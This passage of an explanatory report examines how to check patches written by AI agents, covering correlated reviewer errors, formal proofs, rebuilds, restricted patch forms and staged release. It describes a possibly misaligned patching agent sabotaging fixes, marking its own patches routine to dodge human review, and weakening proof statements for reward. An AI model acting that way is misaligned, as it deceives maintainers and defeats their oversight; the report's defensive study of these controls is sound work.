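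The last two possibilities are the main reason to use a model from another developer. A separately trained model is less likely to share a hidden aim with the model that wrote the patch, but it offers less protection against poisoned data, because developers train on much of the same public text. It may also make many of the same mistakes.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar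 errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

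similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong answer another 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Unrelated models score 0 and identical ones score 1. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

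The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. In a second experiment, models grading other models' answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. A reviewing model from another company might therefore be too generous to a patch if the model that wrote it makes similar mistakes.

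These results are a warning, but they don't directly give a rate of shared misses in code review. A reviewer doesn't choose from a fixed list of wrong answers, and the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. The earlier calculation with shared misses depends on how often a second reviewer misses a flaw that the first one missed.

Data in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provide an estimate of how often a second model misses the same errors as the first. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. In a fresh session, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the 94 errors that Claude had missed, or 69%. If their misses had been unrelated, the figure would have been 57%. In a second review session, Claude missed 86 of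 the same 94, or 91%, partly because it found fewer errors overall.

Together, Claude and GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude sessions found 42.7%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could easily be chance, so GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was the better reviewer rather than because it came from a different developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, scored no better than Claude did when reviewing its own work. On the code samples alone, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4.

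The study has other weaknesses. Song could not check the Claude reviews against raw output, the study used an automatic matching program to identify which errors each review had found, and the main comparison used one of the more favorable pairs of sessions. Across all sessions, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, while pairs of Claude sessions found 30% to 43%. The advantage of mixed pairs is therefore probably real for these models, but its size is uncertain.

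If an operator can run two reviews, a strong model from another developer is a reasonable second reviewer. It probably adds some coverage and is less likely to share the aims of the model that wrote the patch. But the operator shouldn't multiply the two miss rates as if the reviews were independent. A weak model from another developer may add very little.

### Giving the reviewers different evidence

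Two models that read the same patch have the same information and may both find the same bad explanation convincing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an external specification can only check the code against itself. If the author and reviewer also come from the same model family, the chance that both miss a flaw approaches the chance that one does.

For the image program, such a statement could be that no title longer than 64 bytes may reach the copy, whatever its format. This would give a reviewer a reason to check the compressed route. Someone other than the patch's author has to write the statement, because an agent that overlooked the compressed route would probably leave it out of the specification too.

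A September 2026 experiment in *We Fixed the Scorer First* supports this approach. In simulated decisions about risky proposals, different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of them, while reviewers with independent sources of information approved 22.9%. Changing the source of evidence made a difference of 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for changing the models. The proposals weren't necessarily code changes, so the numbers may differ for patches.

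One model could review a patch by reading the code and the original vulnerability report, while another used fuzzing results and new exploit tests. The second model might catch an incomplete fix that looked sensible to the first. Formal proof goes further because it doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment of the code.

### The case for replacing human reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents should take over the review of most code changes because they can look for defects, enforce a project's style and explain changes at lower cost, and they don't get tired. It also argues that having people review everything agents write won't work, because people can't keep up and start approving changes without really checking them.

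The study by He and colleagues supports the point about human review well. PRGuard's detection rates were also at least similar to those of people whom Braz and colleagues told to look for security flaws, though the flaws were different. It finished a typical review in under three minutes.

The evidence that agents are ready to take over is weaker. Monperrus's essay presents no new experiment and relies partly on agents' success at fixing bugs, which is a different skill from finding someone else's bugs. PRGuard, which is more recent than the essay's evidence, still let through about a third of the incomplete fixes.

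Monperrus acknowledges in the essay that a model may silently approve a change it is unsure about, whereas a person would usually voice the doubt. Monperrus also acknowledges that a reviewing model from the same family as the author may miss the kinds of flaw the author tends to produce, and that someone who submits a change may be able to manipulate the reviewing model, for which no complete defense exists. The essay's main answer to silent approvals is to run several independent agents, preferably based on different models, and to require all of them to agree before a change goes in.

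How the agents' opinions are combined makes a large difference. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. For patch review, this favors Monperrus's rule, under which a single objection stops the change, over a majority vote that could overrule the one reviewer who noticed the flaw.

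The drawback is that every reviewer's false alarms count. If three reviewers each flagged 10% of sound patches, together they would flag between 10% and 30%, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped. For 10,000 sound patches, people would have to settle 1,000 to 3,000 objections. At half an hour each, this would take 500 to 1,500 hours, far less than the 5,000 hours needed to read every patch. If agents settled the objections instead, the final decision would again depend on models that might share the same blind spot.

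The proposal also keeps human approval for high-risk changes and for changes the agents are uncertain about. A patch to the Linux kernel or an encryption library would surely count as high-risk, so the argument applies mainly to routine work such as updating dependencies and tidying code. Someone would still have to decide which patches are routine. If that were the patching agent or a copy of it, an agent attempting sabotage could classify its own patches as routine and avoid human review.

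## Proofs, rebuilds and other checks that do not rely on trusting the author

A skillful author can mislead the human and AI reviewers who judge whether a patch is sound. Formal verification replaces part of that judgment with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Other measures compare independently built copies of a program, limit what a patch can change, or reduce the harm if a bad patch gets through.

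### How a proof replaces trust

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. A proof then connects the program's code to that statement in logical steps. A small program called a checker accepts the proof only if every step follows one of a fixed set of rules.

For the image program, the specification could say that the copy in `store_title` never writes outside the 64 bytes of `img->title`. The proof for the complete fix has two cases:

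- If `length` is more than 64, the function returns an error before it reaches the copy, so the copy writes nothing.
- If `length` is 64 or less, the copy fills positions 0 to `length` − 1. The last of these is at most 63, which is the final position in the space.

Every possible length falls into one of these cases, so nobody has to test 2<sup>64</sup> lengths one by one. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the arithmetic in the second case is short:

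```lean
theorem in_bounds (length i : Nat) (checked : length ≤ 64) (written : i < length) : i < 64 :=
  Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le written checked
```

Here `i` is any position the copy writes to. The first line states the theorem, and the second line proves it from the two conditions. If someone removes the condition that `length` is at most 64, Lean rejects the proof. A full proof would also have to connect this arithmetic to the C code.

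The incomplete fix has the same problem. Nothing on the compressed route guarantees that `length` is at most 64, so the claim that the code meets its specification is false, and no agent could prove it, whether honest, compromised or misaligned. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes language models well suited to writing proofs, because the checker rejects any invented step and the agent has to try again.

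Specifications can also catch faults that tests miss. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* describes bugs that real projects merged and later fixed. A formal specification could distinguish the faulty code from the corrected code, but the projects' own tests could not.

Proof checkers can have flaws. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in Lean's checker. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the independent checker Nanoda accepted it too. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but a proof could exploit an unrelated bug in Nanoda at the same time (Lean, 2026). Lean's developers published a fix one hour after someone reported a small example of the bug, according to *Postmortem for Lean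 kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Developers have written versions of Lean's checker in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Kumar's example shows that a determined author may be able to use a different bug in each. Still, a checker would be a much harder target for a saboteur than a tired maintainer, because it is a small program that many experts examine, and one repair protects everyone who uses it.

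### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification used to cost too much for most software. The best-known example is the 2009 proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel. Verifying 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced a project with the verification company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. The libraries already had fuzz tests, each of which feeds data into one part of a library, called an entry point. The project restated the expected result of these tests as a property to prove: for any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

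EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved in a few weeks that 239 entry points cannot crash. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody has to read them. They total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has about 600,000, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. A fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs under 64 MB, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

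The work also uncovered bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude patched bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs. Within the limits of those proofs, users don't have to trust Claude that the repaired programs won't crash.

Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the improvement, because the seL4 proof establishes much more. It shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, while Claude's proofs show only that the tested programs don't fail in certain ways. But verification has also become faster and cheaper on more comparable tasks. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, whereas similar work had previously taken three specialists five months.

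Large projects remain difficult to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers widely used projects of under 200,000 lines the lower-risk place to start, and even those need substantial resources. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines. A proof also applies to only one version of a program, so someone has to repair or replace it after each patch. Apple has verified its encryption library but, according to Inc. Russia, has to be cautious about updates because the checks take so long.

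### What a proof leaves open

A program can satisfy the no-crash property and still do harm. For example, a server could accept a secret password and finish without an error. The specification for `store_title` is narrow as well, since a version that rejected every title would satisfy it. The specification also doesn't require `text` to contain at least `length` bytes, so the copy might read private data from beyond the end of the text.

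Anthropic has measured how much it helps to know which rule to check. In a test described by Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule that its code may never state. For each bug, it had to find an input that the faulty and repaired versions handled differently. The researchers told it the rule in some trials, and in others it had to work the rule out.

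| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which reasons about many inputs at once | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The informal proofs were written arguments that no checker had examined, so the result is about finding bugs, not ruling them out. Newer models had also memorized some of the older bugs during training, which may have inflated the scores. Even so, knowing the rule made a very large difference. A vulnerability report usually supplies one rule, such as the 64-byte limit, but a saboteur could break another that nobody had thought to write down.

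The specification can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI system that translated a false claim into Lean: if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system made x a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5. Any conclusion follows from a condition that can never hold, so the theorem was valid but useless. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

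Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to weaken the statement it is proving. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that it needs experts, but their examples are easy to check. The examples matter for sabotage because a maintainer still has to trust a patching agent that writes both the specification and the proof, unless someone else reads the specification, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Anthropic's project reduced this problem by starting from existing fuzz tests.

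The proofs do not cover inputs larger than 64 MB. They cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a mathematical model of Linux. Most phones and servers use other processors, so their users run a different compiled file from the one with the proof. The proofs also do not cover faulty hardware or secrets that leak through a program's timing.

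A model of a program can also differ from the program. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. Nearly all the descriptions had valid syntax, but they scored only about 46% on how well they matched the code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided modeling the program by working directly on the compiled version, but they still relied on models of the processor and of Linux. Keles (2026) therefore argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead list the proved properties and the assumptions behind the proofs.

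### Thompson's compiler and the rebuilding checks

Code review and many proofs cover source code, but computers run the compiled version. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a tampered compiler that added a backdoor to the login program. Developers usually compile each new version of a compiler with the previous one, and the tampered compiler also copied the tampering into every new compiler it built. Someone could then read the complete source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code.

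David A. Wheeler published a practical reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. The method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin to check a suspect one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source code describes.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
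3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.

David A. Wheeler's method checks a suspect compiler by building its source code with a second compiler, using the result to build the same source again, and comparing the final file with the suspect compiler. The first build may contain different machine instructions from the suspect compiler, but both should translate the same source in the same way. The final file should therefore match the suspect compiler if that compiler has not been tampered with and was built from the same source using itself. A saboteur would have to tamper with both compilers in compatible ways to produce a false match. Wheeler used the method on GCC, a major C compiler. It also exposed a deliberately corrupted version of a small Lisp compiler from earlier work by Wolfgang Goerigk.

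The main work in checking one compiler with another is finding a second compiler that can build the first one from its source code and removing harmless differences between builds. Compilers may insert the date or a folder name, for example. Reproducible builds remove such differences for ordinary programs, so anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Several organizations can then rebuild a release and compare their results with the published copy.

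Debian has worked on reproducible builds since 2013, and more than 90% of its packages now match when rebuilt in the project's tests. Very large builds can match too. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that, in a check of the Riemann hypothesis proof, an isolated computer reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the file.

Independent rebuilding is useful when someone tampers with software after review. In 2020, the security company FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to an update from SolarWinds, which makes network management software. Intruders had tampered with SolarWinds' build system, and up to 18,000 customers installed the affected updates. A rebuild from the developers' clean source code would have produced a different file from the one SolarWinds distributed.

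XZ is a harder case. Part of its backdoor was in the release archives but not in the public source repository, so comparing the two could have revealed it. But archives often contain extra files for legitimate reasons, and distributions that rebuilt from the same bad archive would have produced matching builds.

Rebuilds do not help with a flaw in the source code. If a hundred organizations compiled the incomplete fix, they would get identical programs, and a compressed 5,000-byte title would overflow in all of them. Patching agents mainly submit source code, so rebuilds offer little protection against a sabotaged patch unless the agent can also tamper with the build or the release. A proof about the compiled program covers more than a rebuild does. It would fail for the incomplete fix if its specification included compressed titles, and Keles points out that it also removes the need to trust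 the compiler.

### Giving the author less freedom

An operator can make sabotage harder by limiting the kinds of change a patching agent can make. One strict rule would let it add only checks of the form `if (condition) return ERROR;`, where the condition may read values but not change them or call other functions. A simple program could enforce this. The rule would have blocked the two lines that someone added to the Linux kernel's CVS copy in 2003, because their condition changed a value.

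Such a patch can't add a new password or send data anywhere, though a badly placed check might still reject valid input or skip a necessary step. The rule also doesn't prevent fixes that leave gaps. Both fixes to the image program satisfy it. In the XFS case described earlier, it would have allowed the incomplete first fix, which added a check, but rejected the complete one, which changed a variable's type.

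There is little direct evidence on how much such rules help. PatchBench suggests that they would often exclude the correct fix, since the real fix for every bug it covers was outside the functions in the crash report. But most changes in the kernel's AI-heavy test release were one or two lines long, so many routine patches might comply. An operator could accept those and send the rest to a person for closer review.

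Compilers can also add checks that the patch's author might forget or leave out. Google DeepMind used CodeMender to annotate parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, with buffer sizes. A compiler uses these annotations to insert a bounds check wherever the program might go past the end of a buffer. In 2023 attackers used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones, and Popa and Flynn say that these checks would have made it unexploitable.

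With suitable notes, the compiler would protect the copy in `store_title` on both routes, even if the agent had patched only one. The program would stop instead of overflowing, which is much safer, but an attacker could still use this to crash a server. The notes can give the compiler wrong information where annotated code receives memory from unannotated code.

The best evidence for compiler-inserted checks comes from wider use. Google reported in 2024 that adding bounds checks to its C++ library slowed its servers by an average of 0.3%, uncovered more than 1,000 bugs and reduced one common kind of memory crash by 30%. These checks miss some memory errors, and they can't detect when a user gets access to a file they shouldn't have.

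Memory-safe languages such as Rust go further by preventing most overflows and most uses of memory after it has been freed. Google reported in November 2025 that it had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. Android's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. The new and old code may differ in other ways, but those differences could not explain most of such a large gap.

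But rewriting existing programs is expensive, and the new version can contain new mistakes. Rust programmers can also switch off some of the protections in marked sections, which reviewers should read first. The compiler has to be correct too, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers recently found an undisclosed bug in the Rust compiler. Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic errors. Llama's outdated password check, for instance, was written in Python, which is memory-safe.

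### A second fix for comparison

An operator can also ask a second agent to fix the same vulnerability without seeing the first patch, then run both versions on many inputs. If one agent put the check in `read_plain_title` and the other put it in `store_title`, the two versions would handle a long compressed title differently. Someone would still have to generate such a title, perhaps with a fuzzer, and decide which version was right.

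Writing another patch is cheap, at two or three dollars per attempt in FLAWED. Settling disagreements between patches takes more work, partly because two sound fixes can behave differently. For example, one might reject a long title while the other shortens it. Codex succeeded 59% of the time on PatchBench. Two agents with that success rate and independent errors would both be right only 35% of the time, so on tasks that hard the operator might have to examine most pairs of patches.

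PatchBench shows that comparing patches can work when one of them is good. Comparing outputs with those of the reference patches helped expose faults in Codex patches that had passed every security check. A second agent's patch would be a less reliable standard than a reference patch.

Both agents might also make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people each write a program to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each program. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. If Codex and a second agent each leave a gap in 18% of patches, and their errors are independent, both would leave one in about 3% of patches. If the second agent left a gap in 60% of the cases where Codex did, both would leave one in about 11%.

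As with AI reviewers, the second agent should preferably run a model from another developer. It should get the exploit test without the reporter's explanation, which could mislead both agents. The comparison would still miss a backdoor in only one patch if none of the inputs activated it.

### Limiting the damage

If a bad patch gets through, a signed record of origin helps people find related ones. The record uses a cryptographic signature to link a program to the source code, build system and account that produced it. Free tools can create these records automatically. For AI-written patches, the record could also name the model and its operator, which the kernel's "Assisted-by" tag may leave out. Complete records would also make a search less likely to miss some patches, as the Minnesota search did.

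A valid signature doesn't mean the software is safe. SolarWinds had signed the updates that contained the backdoor, and Jia Tan had authority to publish XZ releases. A signature only makes it harder for anyone other than the signer to replace or alter the software unnoticed.

An operator could also lie about which model wrote a patch, or an intruder could substitute another model's output. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that can prove which model generated a given reply. Producing the proof took about 72 times as much work per graphics processor as running the model normally, and checking it took about 17 seconds. That may be practical for a few sensitive patches. But a proof can't show whether the model was misaligned or whether a hostile bug report had misled it.

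Staged release limits how many people receive a bad patch at first. Suppose a million machines use a program and a new patch makes it crash on one machine in 10,000 each day. If the project sends the patch to 1% of the machines, it has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one crash on the first day. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once and disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for such updates.

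Staging helped in the XZ case too, because distributions test new versions before releasing them to most users. But a backdoor that didn't slow down logins could have passed through every stage, and the delay would have helped only if someone used it to examine the code.

Delaying a security patch is also dangerous. Researchers built working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure. If a project gave a patch to 1% of users and waited a week, the other 99% would remain exposed to a flaw that the patch had helped reveal. For urgent fixes, a first stage of a few hours might be a sensible compromise, though it would mainly catch crashes.

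Rolling back to the previous version has a similar drawback because it restores the original vulnerability. Users of the image program would be worse off if they rolled back the incomplete fix, since plain titles would overflow again. They would need a corrected patch instead. If the patch contains a backdoor, rolling back may be the better choice while developers prepare a new fix, but it can't recover data that an intruder has already copied.
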